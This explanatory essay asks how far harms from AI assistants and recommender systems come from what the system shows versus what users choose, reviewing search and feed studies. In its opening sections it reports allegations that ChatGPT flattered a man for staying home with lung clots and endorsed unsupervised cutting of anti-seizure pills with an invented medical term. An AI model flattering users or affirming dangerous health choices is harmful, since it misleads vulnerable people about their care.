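# Exposure and Engagement in AI Assistants: Separating What the System Shows from What Users Choose

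## The question and the background it needs

Researchers who study how people get information online measure both exposure and engagement. Exposure is what a platform, such as a search engine or a news feed, puts on a person's screen. Engagement is what the person then chooses to do, such as clicking a link. Researchers separated the two during a long debate about "filter bubbles", over how far algorithms and readers themselves are each responsible for the narrow or unreliable information people get. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now answer many of the questions that people used to type into a search engine, and some of the answers do harm. It is less clear that the same split works for assistants, because they write their answers in response to what the user wrote.

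Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on July 22, 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The details here are allegations from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), not court findings. Winters had seen a series of doctors about gut and pelvic problems since 2022, and in 2024 he began asking ChatGPT about them. On June 8, 2025, he became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to leave the pulpit. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nervous system, and recommended rest in a recliner. Later that month, he wrote to ChatGPT that people in his church "think I'm crazy for not going to the hospital". It replied that he was doing something "incredibly brave" and had chosen "a calm, deliberate, and physiologically sound path to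 recovery". He stayed at home. On July 13, an emergency crew took him to hospital with blood clots in both lungs, which his doctors attributed to lack of movement. They added that smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness.

What ChatGPT showed Winters is hard to separate from what he chose. If ChatGPT were a search engine, one would say that it showed him a wrong diagnosis and some praise, and that he chose to consult it, what to tell it, and to stay in the chair. But his message already contained the decision not to go to hospital, and it presented the people who disagreed as calling him crazy, which more or less invites a reply that takes his side. He made that decision after earlier replies had recommended rest. The diagnosis is also hard to classify, because Winters' lawyers attribute it to ChatGPT, while one of his doctors wrote that he was "self-diagnosed from the internet".

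In another case, the idea of cutting pills came from the user, and a false claim about what doctors tolerate came from the system. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports on Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy. ChatGPT had earlier suggested "microdosing", but it was Wan who asked whether they could "cut the pills ourselves" without telling her doctor. ChatGPT answered "yes, you can absolutely do that" and added that this was a common practice called "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told the *New York Times* they had never heard. Wan later died of a seizure. Her parents allege that ChatGPT also designed a schedule for tapering her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

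Sometimes nobody can separate what the system showed from what the user chose. Popular Science's *Man develops psychosis following ChatGPT's salt-free diet* describes a man who consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet and then took bromide in its place for three months. His doctors suspected that his prompt didn't look like a medical question, and that ChatGPT therefore offered bromide as a substitute for some other purpose, such as cleaning. They couldn't confirm this because they never got the chat logs.

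These cases cover most of the harms at issue. Winters came to hold a false belief about his illness, and both he and the man who took bromide made bad decisions about their health. One-sided information is a distinct harm, because an answer can omit the reasons to go to hospital without saying anything false. The remaining harm is reinforced delusion, in which the assistant confirms and elaborates an unfounded belief the person already held. The firms behind the Winters suit have sued chatbot makers over delusions before, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Deliberate misuse against other people, such as asking an assistant for help with a scam, is a separate subject because the user wants the harm and it falls on somebody outside the conversation.

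### Selective exposure, echo chambers and filter bubbles

People argued about who is responsible for a bad information diet before chatbots existed, and the vocabulary for this debate comes from research on news and politics. Selective exposure is the tendency to choose information that agrees with what one already believes. It can happen without a computer, as when a conservative buys only conservative newspapers.

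An echo chamber is a setting in which most of the information a person sees fits the views they already had, mainly because of their own choices. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, include among these choices the sites people go to directly, the words they search for and the people they connect with. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in discussions of the internet in 2001.

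A filter bubble is a similarly narrow setting in which an algorithm selects what a person sees, usually based on what they did before. The activist Eli Pariser introduced the term in 2011. In an interview for The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he described it as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which the personalised filters of companies like Google and Facebook build for each user. He got the idea from a Google blog post announcing that search was now personalised for everyone. He and a friend then tried it and got almost entirely different results. In his TED talk (transcript at digitalcast), he stressed that "you don't decide what gets in" and don't see what the filters remove. Diggit Magazine's *Filter Bubble* adds that, in his account, each person is alone in the bubble, whereas viewers of a partisan TV channel share theirs and know what they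 are watching.

Pariser said in the same talk that the contents of the bubble depend partly on users, because the filters respond to who they are and what they do, and favour whatever they are most likely to click. Echo chambers and filter bubbles therefore differ in who does the selecting at the moment something appears, or fails to appear, on the screen. A reader who skips every left-leaning headline in a mixed list is building an echo chamber, but if the system leaves those headlines out the next month because the reader skipped them, the reader is in a filter bubble.

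Researchers wanted to tell these two ideas apart because, as Robertson and colleagues point out, both predict that partisans will see and select a lot of material that suits their side. Suppose a strong Republican's browsing history is full of right-leaning sites. The history alone isn't enough to tell whether the search engine showed little else or the reader passed over other sites. The difference affects what to do about it, because changing the ranking could help a reader who never saw the alternatives but would do much less for one who saw them and wasn't interested. To find out, researchers have to record both what appeared on the screen and what people clicked.

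Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, collected definitions of the filter bubble that contradict each other. One of them, from the media scholar Axel Bruns, is about groups of people who choose to talk mainly among themselves, which makes the bubble a result of user choice. Stray and his co-authors would drop terms like “filter bubble” and instead study a loop in which what people engage with affects what the platform shows them, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with next.

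They are right that the labels are muddled, but the distinction still holds, and their own argument uses it. Of the three links in their loop, they write, the algorithm determines only the one from engagement to what the platform shows. The other two depend on psychology and society. They also point out, as the older debate often did not, that a narrow media diet matters only if it changes what somebody thinks. For assistants, this means that a bad answer on the screen isn't yet a harm of the kind Winters describes, because he had to believe the answer and then act on it.

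### How an assistant produces an answer

Whereas a search engine or a feed mostly selects from what other people wrote, an assistant composes new text, and several parties influence its content.

The process starts with the prompt, the message the user writes. A prompt can contain a question, opinions, personal facts and instructions, and it often includes files. Winters uploaded X-rays and laboratory results, and once, while lying on the floor, he sent a photograph showing how far he was from his recliner.

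The model is the trained neural network that writes the answers, and the assistant is the whole product built around it. The company that runs the product, called the operator, writes instructions that the software normally sends the model ahead of the user's prompt. These instructions may set the tone, forbid some topics or require a warning on medical questions, and users usually can't see them. Two assistants built on the same model can answer the same question differently because their instructions differ.

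Many assistants then add memory, which is information saved from earlier conversations. According to Tech Justice Law, OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025 so that it gathered memories from past chats in the background, without the user asking. One stored note about Winters was that he believed in "trusting God more". His lawyers connect such memories, and his earlier chats about the Bible, with the preacherly tone of the medical replies he got that summer. That is plausible, but he may also have brought up his faith again in the medical chats, in which case the replies could have sounded the same without memory.

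For some questions, the assistant also retrieves pages from the web or a private collection of documents. Typically the model writes the search query, and the software fetches the results and adds passages from them to the model's input. Answers without retrieval rely on what the model learned in training. The context is all the input the model has when it begins to answer, from the operator's instructions to the latest prompt.

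Next comes generation. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the context, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. If *c* is the context and the answer consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of that answer is

P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *c*) = P(*y*₁ | *c*) × P(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

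The context *c* appears in every factor, so the user's wording and the operator's instructions can affect every word of the answer. The formula gives a probability, and the software commonly picks tokens partly at random, so the same context can produce a different answer on another run. The probabilities come from training, first on a huge body of text and then in further rounds in which the developer rewards some kinds of answer over others. Many current models write out some reasoning before the answer, and the user may see all of it, a summary or none of it.

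Last, the assistant may attach cited sources, which are the pages it links to in the answer. These can differ from the pages it read. For example, it might read ten pages and link to three. It might also put a link beside a sentence that the linked page doesn't support.

The user sees only their own prompt, the answer and perhaps some links. A page of search results shows several things the user could have clicked instead, but an assistant's answer usually appears alone. The user can't easily tell how it would have differed if the assistant's memory or the wording of the question had been different.

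The wording of the question matters especially because of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the evidence supports. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, nor is ordinary politeness.

The "incredibly brave" reply looks sycophantic. We could be surer if we knew what ChatGPT would have written to a man with the same symptoms who was already on his way to hospital and whose church thought he was overreacting. If it called him "incredibly brave" too, the praise depended on what the user had already chosen and had little to do with the medicine.

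### Three meanings of "attribute"

Discussions of these cases often depend on the word "attribute", which people use in different ways. An epidemiologist who attributes some lung cancers to smoking is making a causal claim. Robertson and colleagues use "attributable" in this sense when they ask where differences in people's search results come from. A clearer term is "causal share", which means the part of a difference in outcome that is assigned to one cause under a stated comparison. The comparison has to be stated because the share depends on it. For example, what happened to Winters can be compared with what would have happened if the reply had urged him to go to hospital, or if he had never used ChatGPT, and there is no reason to expect both comparisons to give the same share.

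A lawyer who attributes an injury to a company usually means that the company is morally or legally responsible for it. An editor who asks a reporter to attribute a quotation only wants to know where it came from, and the plain word for that is "cite".

One of these meanings can apply without the others. If the doctors were right about the smaller clots, an illness had a large causal share in Winters' emergency, and nobody is responsible for an illness of that kind. Conversely, suppose two factories each dump enough poison into a river to kill all the fish. The fish would have died even if only one factory had done this, but most people would still hold both responsible. An assistant can also cite a page, by linking to it, that made no difference to its answer.

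OpenAI's response to the suit shows how easily the senses are confused. The company said it is an oversimplification to treat chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions or outcomes", as quoted in KYMA's *Florida man sues OpenAI after ChatGPT's guidance lands him in the hospital* (2026). As a claim about causal share, this is almost certainly true, since hardly any medical decision has a single cause. But it does little to settle who is responsible, because people often have to answer for harms they only partly caused.

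Winters' lawyers call his emergency a "direct result" of what ChatGPT did and failed to do, but the chat logs alone can't establish that. Winters was frustrated with doctors long before he opened ChatGPT, and the emergency staff who examined him after the sermon had told him that he appeared stable. On the other hand, people at his church thought he should go to hospital, and his wife is a registered nurse. With a more careful reply, he might have gone in June, or he might have stayed in the recliner anyway.

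## Exposure, follows and engagement in search and news feeds

Exposure and engagement are easier to separate in search than in Winters' conversations with ChatGPT, because the links on a results page exist before anybody searches for them. A program can record which links appeared on the screen and which ones the person opened. Robertson and colleagues did this for Google Search around the US elections of 2018 and 2020, and published the work first as a preprint and then in *Nature*.

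### What counts as exposure, a follow and engagement

The *Nature* version of *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023) defines exposure as "the URLs shown to users by online platforms" and engagement as "the URLs selected by users".

In the preprint's longer definitions, exposure is any content that appears on a user's screen, "including links, text, and media", although Robertson and colleagues measured only the links on Google's results pages. Engagement is "the actions taken by a user in their web browser", such as clicking a link, typing or pasting an address, or switching tabs. It includes actions on sites unrelated to Google. A follow is an engagement conditional on an exposure, meaning a person sees search results, a feed or recommendations and then "visits a URL within the next minute".

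Suppose somebody searches for election results, sees ten links and clicks the one to CNN after 20 seconds. All ten links are exposures, and the click is both a follow and an engagement. If the same person types in Fox News's address the next morning, that visit counts only as an engagement.

The one-minute limit is a convention from earlier research, which used it to decide whether a visit to a news site came from a source such as Facebook. It misclassifies some visits. A click after two minutes of studying the results isn't counted as a follow, while a visit to a familiar address typed in within the minute is, even if the person had lost interest in the search. A person who reads an AI-written answer at the top of the results may also learn everything they wanted to know from that exposure without clicking anything.

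The team wrote an extension for Chrome and Firefox that saved the first page of Google results as it appeared for each search, except in private windows. Another program then extracted the links. In 2018, the team measured follows with Google History, Google's own log of what an account holder clicks. Google then changed that service, so in 2020 the extension logged which browser tab was active. In both years, the data on overall engagement came from the browser's history. Because the team measured follows differently in the two years, a change in follows between 2018 and 2020 isn't good evidence that people's behavior changed.

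The participants weren't typical either. In 2018, the team deliberately recruited many strong partisans, and 11.5% of the 3,106 people who took the survey installed the extension. In 2020, only 0.4% of 189,711 did. People willing to let researchers watch their browsing may well browse differently from other people.

### How far apart Republicans and Democrats were

Each news site had a partisanship score between −1 and 1, based on who shared its links on Twitter. A site shared only by registered Democrats would score −1, and one shared only by Republicans would score 1. The *New York Times* scored −0.26 and Fox News 0.61. A score of zero means that equal proportions of both groups shared the site, not that the site was neutral.

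People look mostly at the top of a results page, so the score for a page gives more weight to the sites near the top. If *s*₁ is the score of the highest news site on the page, *s*₂ the score of the next one and so on, the average down to position *i* is

*B*(*i*) = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ᵢ) / *i*

and the score for a page with *r* news sites is the average of these averages:

*B*ʷ = (*B*(1) + … + *B*(*r*)) / *r*

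With three news sites on the page, the top one accounts for about 61% of the score, the middle one for 28% and the bottom one for 11%. For the sites people visited, the team took a plain average over visits. The exposure and engagement figures therefore use the same site scores but weight them differently.

The table gives the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat, taken from the preprint. The exposure samples come from Stening (2023), *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan*, which came out at the same time as the *Nature* article. The preprint has the same number of searches for 2020 but attributes them to 459 people.

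| Measure | Data, 2018 | Data, 2020 | Gap, 2018 | Gap, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 102,114 searches by 275 people | 226,035 searches by 418 people | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Follows | 279,680 by 262 people | 212,796 by 459 people | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Overall engagement | 14.7 million URLs, 333 people | 31.2 million URLs, 688 people | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The exposure gap in 2020 was slightly larger than the distance between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. That year's gap in overall engagement matched the distance between Fox News and Breitbart, a site further to the right. In both years, people's browsing was three to four times as divided as the results Google showed them.

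That ratio overstates the role of user choice on Google, because overall engagement also includes news sites people reached in other ways. Follows are the better comparison for what users did on the results page. The gap in follows was 1.7 times the exposure gap in 2018 and 2.6 times in 2020. These ratios describe a pattern but may not show what caused it.

After accounting for what people searched for, Robertson and colleagues found that the sites strong Republicans followed leaned further right than those independents followed, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. They found no reliable difference between strong Democrats and independents. Both groups of strong partisans favoured their own side in overall engagement, but the evidence that people select from a results page along party lines comes mainly from Republicans.

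### What the unreliable-news figures count

The team also counted visits to unreliable news sites. They classed a site as unreliable if it scored below 60 out of 100 with NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sites, or appeared on an earlier research team's list of fake-news sites.

The preprint's headline figures for exposure, 2.05% in 2018 and 0.72% in 2020, appear to be the unreliable share of all news links shown. A supplementary table lists them that way and gives 2.46% and 1.18% for results pages. The main text instead describes the headline figures as the shares of results pages that contained at least one unreliable site, which looks like a slip. Page shares would be wrong to compare with the percentages for clicks, because a page with more links is more likely to include an unreliable one. If the table is right, the preprint's comparison of exposure with clicks is fairer than the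 main text makes it seem.

The same table shows what share of all links were unreliable, whether or not they led to news. All these percentages are for the average participant.

| Unreliable sites as a share of | Exposure | Follows | Overall engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| News links, 2018 | 2.05% | 2.36% | 3.03% |
| News links, 2020 | 0.72% | 2.03% | 1.86% |
| All links, 2018 | 0.12% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
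| All links, 2020 | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

In 2020, then, unreliable news was no more common in people's browsing as a whole than in their search results. The two ways of counting give different answers because Google showed people a lot of news that they didn't go on to read. News sites made up 14.7% of the links in the average participant's results that year but only 3.2% of the pages they visited. The news they did visit was more often unreliable than the news in their results.

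The size of that difference also depends on the data source. The 1.86% comes from browser histories. The figure is 0.99% in the log of active tabs, which the team considers a more direct measure of what people were looking at. That isn't far above the 0.72% for exposure.

Participants also followed only 195 links to unreliable sites in all of the 2020 data, and 7.2% of participants, or about 33 people, accounted for 90% of those follows. A few people with different habits could have changed the result. The evidence is stronger for partisan news than for unreliable news, although the article's abstract presents the two together.

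### Whose choice is the query?

Even the small differences in exposure mostly disappeared when Robertson and colleagues controlled for what people had typed. They summarised each person's queries as nine numbers, using a statistical method based on which words tend to occur together, and held these numbers and demographic characteristics constant when comparing people. In the final version, *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed*, the differences in strong partisans' exposure to partisan news were not significant after this adjustment.

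Comparing the results that Republicans and Democrats get when they type the same words is a sensible way to look for a filter bubble. If the results are the same, Google isn't sorting users by party. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, described the finding in Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?*, saying that Google "is surfacing this content evenly among users with different political views".

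But search results can be bad even when everyone gets the same ones. If everyone who searches for a particular conspiracy theory gets a page full of sites promoting it, whatever their politics, they will see far more unreliable news than people who don't search for it. An analysis that holds the query constant will attribute this difference to the query, even though Google chose those ten links from everything it could have shown. Because the study counts the query as the user's choice, it measures Google's role only by whether people who search for the same thing get different results.

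I would not call this a flaw, since personalisation is what the filter-bubble debate was about.

Robertson and colleagues say their result doesn't mean the design of Google's algorithms is unproblematic, because some participants saw highly partisan and unreliable news.

The result also depends on how Google chose to rank results. David Lazer, another of the researchers, told Stening that Google could plausibly have moved people's favourite news sites up in their results, which might have made those people happier, "but they don't." A company that did this would probably produce a larger exposure gap with the same users.

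Another limit is that the extension ran only on desktop computers, while many people get their news on phones. Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies online information at the Sapienza University of Rome, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023) that the study covers one platform during two election periods, when people are unusually engaged with politics. He thought the study was well designed, but he didn't accept that a study of Google could challenge claims about echo chambers on social media.

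The scores also apply to whole sites, so a conservative column in the *New York Times* counts the same as a liberal one. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, used a language model to score about a million articles from some 100 US outlets, and found that 70% of the variation in slant was within outlets. The gap between what Republicans and Democrats read on Facebook was 53% larger with article scores than with outlet scores. Robertson and colleagues may therefore have underestimated how divided people's reading was. They may also have underestimated the exposure gap, if Google showed the two groups different articles from the same sites, so it's hard to say which way article scores would shift the comparison between exposure and reading.

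### Four stages on Facebook

A news feed needs no query, and what appears in it depends on whom a person knows, what those people share and how the platform ranks it, so there are more steps to separate than in search. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic made the best-known attempt in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (*Science*, 2015). They studied 10.1 million US users who stated their political leaning in their profiles, over six months from July 2014. They examined links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, and called a link cross-cutting if most of the people who shared it had the opposite political leaning to the user.

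They then measured how much of the news was cross-cutting at four stages:

- *Random* is what people would get if they received links from random users. About 45% of the hard news would have been cross-cutting for liberals and 40% for conservatives.
- *Potential from network* is what a person's friends actually shared. The share was 24% for liberals and 35% for conservatives.
- *Exposed* is what appeared on screen in the person's News Feed after Facebook's algorithm had ranked the stories.
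- *Selected* is what the person clicked.

Over the six months, friends' shares of hard news created about 3.8 billion potential exposures for these users. Of these, 903 million became actual exposures, and 59 million led to clicks.

Friends made the largest difference, especially for liberals. The dispute is about the last two steps. For ranking, Bakshy and colleagues compared the chance that a cross-cutting story appeared in the feed with the chance that a story from the person's own side did. The reduction due to ranking is

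1 − P(appears | cross-cutting) / P(appears | own side)

and the reduction due to clicking is the same expression with the chance of a click on a story that has appeared. Ranking reduced cross-cutting news by 5% for conservatives and 8% for liberals. Clicking reduced it by 17% for conservatives and 6% for liberals.

From this they concluded that "individual choices more than algorithms" limit exposure to challenging content. The article's own figures support this for conservatives, for whom clicking had more than three times the effect of ranking, but contradict it for liberals, for whom ranking had the larger effect (8% against 6%). Similarly, in the Google study, strong Republicans clicked along party lines but strong Democrats did not.

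The summary that *Science* printed with the article says that people encountered roughly 15% less cross-cutting content because of ranking and clicked on 70% less of it. Both figures are quite different from those in the article itself.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci and the communication scholar Christian Sandvig were among those who criticized the sample as soon as the article appeared. Most people don't put their politics in their Facebook profile, and those who do may choose their news differently from those who don't. Bakshy and his co-authors acknowledge this limit and confine their conclusion to "the population under study here". The title and abstract are worded less carefully, and people remember the sentence about individual choice.

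Facebook employed and funded all three authors. They state that the company placed no restrictions on the study's design or publication beyond its data policy and ethics review. Only Facebook had the records of what appeared on people's screens, so outsiders couldn't have done the study. This makes the data valuable, but it is also a reason to want an independent check.

A harder problem is that ranking and clicking affect each other. Facebook ranked stories partly by how often the user had clicked on links to the same websites before, so some of the 5% and 8% reflects earlier choices. People also click less on stories further down the feed. Bakshy and colleagues adjusted for position when they estimated the effect of clicking, which is reasonable if the aim is to isolate what people prefer. But if the algorithm puts a cross-cutting story in twentieth place and the user doesn't click it because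 it is so far down, neither figure includes that loss. The story appeared in the feed, so it doesn't count as a loss from ranking, and the adjustment removes the effect of position from the loss due to clicking.

### Something on the screen may go unread

These studies count a link as exposure if it appeared, whether or not anybody looked at it. People can also learn something from an article's summary in their feed without clicking, as Bakshy and colleagues note. Attention, which comes between exposure and a click, is much harder to record than either.

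Barrie, Atalay, and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, built a mock social media site. Participants had two minutes to scroll through 100 political posts in a British study, or 120 in each of three American ones. Half the posts leaned left and half leaned right, and everyone in a study got the same posts in a random order. Each post was cut off after about 100 characters, so people had to click "Read more" to see the rest. They could also like or share it. The researchers counted a "Read more" click as attention and only likes and shares as engagement. Robertson and colleagues would count all three as engagement, because the user chooses to do them.

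People's politics were only weakly related to which posts they opened. Averaged over the four studies, a person one standard deviation further to the right had only about 8% higher odds of opening a right-leaning post rather than a left-leaning one. For likes and shares, the same difference in ideology nearly doubled the odds, and it more than tripled them in the American study with the most representative sample.

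A researcher who saw only these people's likes and shares would conclude that they lived in echo chambers, even though they were reading fairly widely. This is a problem for studies of public social media data, which often contain little besides likes and shares. It is less of a problem for the Google and Facebook studies, because clicking a link to read it is closer to clicking "Read more" than to liking a post.

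People don't usually read the news for two minutes on an unfamiliar site. Barrie and colleagues point out that the first 100 characters of a post may not have revealed its politics. On a real platform, the poster's name and picture often do, and people might then skip more posts from the other side. Counting "Read more" clicks also misses everyone who got what they wanted from the visible text.

Exposure can be uncertain when it is measured from a company's records. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) audited a mobile news app using its logs from January to June 2026. The logs contain the daily lists of articles the app generated for each user, with 95,143 recommendations in total, but they don't record whether a given recommendation appeared on the user's screen or whether a click came before or after that day's list. These recommendations are therefore only possible exposures,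 unlike the pages saved by the browser extension, which people actually had in front of them.

Park compared the lists with 17,512 clicks. Clicked articles appeared in that day's list 11.29% of the time, compared with 9.13% for a baseline drawn from the articles available on the same date. The lists were therefore somewhat related to what people read, but many clicks came through other parts of the app, such as headlines, category tabs, search and notifications. Treating the recommendation log as a record of everything the app showed would wrongly attribute all those clicks to users finding articles by themselves.

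Park also identified a bias in comparing the variety of what people see with the variety of what they click. If somebody sees 100 articles and clicks five, the clicks will almost always look narrower than the recommendations, because five articles can't cover many topics. Park therefore drew a random sample of each person's recommendations, equal in number to their clicks, and compared the clicks with that. Much of the apparent difference disappeared. Among the 251 users with enough data, clicks were still somewhat narrower than recommendations, by 0.082 on a concentration index that adds up the squared share of each news category. The index is 0.25 for somebody who divides their reading equally among four categories and 0.5 for somebody who divides it equally between two.

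## How much of an outcome is due to the system and how much to the user

On Google, people's clicks were more partisan than the results they saw. From this, Robertson and colleagues conclude that exposure to and engagement with partisan or unreliable news there are "not primarily driven by algorithmic curation, but by users' own choices". The measurements don't establish this by themselves. Getting from the one to the other takes an argument like this:

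1. Users select more partisan content than the system shows them.
2. What the system shows measures the system's contribution.
3. The excess of what users select over what the system shows measures the users' contribution.
4. So users are the main cause of their partisan reading.

Premise 1 can be checked by measurement, and it holds for partisan news on Google, though mainly because of strong Republicans. Premises 2 and 3 are harder to accept because each attributes a number to either the system or the user when both affect it.

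Someone who accepts all three premises may still not reach the conclusion. Premise 3 implies that one can subtract exposure from follows, though Robertson and colleagues don't do this. For the partisan gap in 2020, the subtraction attributes 0.059 to users and 0.037 to Google. For 2018, it attributes 0.044 to users and 0.062 to Google. The users' share is larger in both years only if one uses overall engagement instead of follows. The subtraction is also rough, because the study weighted exposure and follows differently.

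### What the system shows depends on the user

A search engine's results depend on the query, and a feed depends on the user's subscriptions and past clicks. Under Premise 2, all of this counts as the system's contribution.

A defender can reply that this mistake makes the system look worse than it is. If differences in what people typed caused part of the gap in Google's results, then Google's part was smaller than the whole gap and the users' part was larger. The gap in what the system shows would then be an upper limit on its contribution, and the conclusion would still hold.

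This reply works only if the system and the user move the gap in the same direction. If, for example, partisans' queries would have produced a gap of 0.10 under a simpler ranking and Google's ranking reduced it to 0.037, Google would have changed the gap by 0.063, so 0.037 would not be an upper limit on its influence. To find out whether this happened, researchers need a baseline for what the user would have seen from a different system.

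Researchers have compared feeds with several baselines. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that put the newest tweets first. The tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan by 0.24 standard deviations. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, approximated having no recommender with one that picks items at random. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* modelled what bots would have seen if only observable engagement, such as plays, likes and shares, had determined the recommendations.

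The same algorithm could look partisan compared with one of these baselines and neutral compared with another, because the baselines differ in whose choices they reflect. A chronological feed still consists of posts from accounts the user picked, a random feed doesn't, and a feed driven by engagement reflects the choices of everyone else on the platform.

### What users choose depends on what the system shows

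Premise 3 has the opposite problem. People can only click on what they are shown, and its position affects what they choose. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that ranking influenced people's choice of news more than familiarity with an outlet did. Google also brought news sites a more politically mixed audience. On a political scale from 0 to 10, the average variance within a site's audience was 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for other visits. People may use Google for different kinds of news than they look for directly, but some of them probably read outlets they wouldn't otherwise have visited.

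In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this by building a YouTube-like site with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next one from four recommendations. For some participants, two of the four agreed with the video they had just watched and two disagreed. For others, three agreed and one disagreed.

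With the three-to-one split, the liberal share of the videos chosen rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 points among conservatives. Random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points, the same as the shift among conservatives. But in every group, the share of chosen videos that supported the participants' own side was 4.1 to 5.3 points higher than random choice would produce.

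The experiment establishes that both the system and the user affected the slant, but the ratio between their effects, 12 points to 5, doesn't show that the system mattered more, because it depends partly on how far the researchers tilted the list. They chose a three-to-one split. If all four recommendations had leaned the same way, the user's choice couldn't have affected the slant at all. The tilt had little effect on people's opinions, at least in sessions that averaged 23 minutes.

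Earlier exposure can also affect choices long afterwards. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm subscribed to at least one conservative account by the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Their views on policy and current events also became somewhat more conservative. Among people who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off made no significant difference to their subscriptions to conservative accounts or their political views.

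Gauthier and colleagues say the likely explanation for this asymmetry is that people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. A researcher who ran only the second half of the experiment would find that the feed had no effect and, under premise 3, would credit the users with choosing those accounts. The subscription figures for chronological users come from only 556 people, so their exact size is uncertain, but the asymmetry also appears in political attitudes.

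What people want might also change. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards one spot, and a short-sighted recommender did so less. The simulations show how the effect could arise but don't measure its size on a real platform. Engagement also doesn't always express a preference, since a reply can express dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that Democrats on X reply to posts that clash with their values, and that the algorithm responds by showing them more, though nobody has yet tested that explanation causally.

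Premise 3 is most convincing when different people see the same thing. If two people get the same results page and one clicks on Fox News while the other clicks on CNN, the page can't explain the difference between them. Robertson and colleagues found roughly this: after they accounted for queries, strong Republicans still clicked further to the right than independents. This is good evidence that users differ in what they select. But the page could still have had a large influence on what people read, since they might all have read something else if it had shown other links. The conclusion that users are the "main cause" can refer to the differences between people or to the reading itself, and the evidence supports only the first.

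### Bots that copy a person and then stop

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to provide a proper comparison. As they point out, real users' browsing records don't show what they would have watched otherwise. Bots that always follow recommendations show where the recommender leads, but not whether a person would have chosen more extreme videos on their own.

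The team's solution was to start with real viewing histories. They took sequences of exactly 120 YouTube videos that a panelist had watched in a row, from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. They chose 125 of these sequences, which they call focal users: 32 contained almost exclusively centrist content, and 93 contained varying amounts of far-right content. Such far-right histories made up only 1.12% of all the sequences, so the team included far more of them than a random sample would.

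For each focal user, the experiment then went as follows:

1. Four bots logged in to YouTube accounts with cleared histories. All four watched the focal user's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each of them.
2. One bot, the control, went on to watch the 60 videos that the real person had watched next.
3. The other three stopped copying the person and followed a rule for 60 videos. One always played the "up next" video at the top of the sidebar, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
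4. The researchers gave every video the partisanship score of its channel and compared the control with each of the other bots.

The scores average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and higher scores are further right. Because YouTube doesn't always recommend the same videos to identical accounts, the team ran the experiment two or three times for most focal users. They defined the user's preference as

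preference = experience − algorithm

where "experience" is the score of what the control watched and "algorithm" is the score of what a rule-following bot watched. A positive result means that the real person's videos were further right than the ones the recommender led to.

The team then used a regression to predict this difference from the first 60 videos:

preference = *α* + *β*₁*t* + *β*₂*n*(centre) + *β*₃*n*(right) + *β*₄*n*(far right)

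Here *t* is how far along the bot was, and each *n* is the number of videos of that kind among the first 60. The estimated *α* was 0.029 for the up-next bot, 0.016 for the random sidebar bot and 0.047 for the random homepage bot. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take these positive values as confirmation that recommendations moderate what people watch. They conclude that consumption mostly reflects individual preferences and that recommendations play, "if anything, a moderating role".

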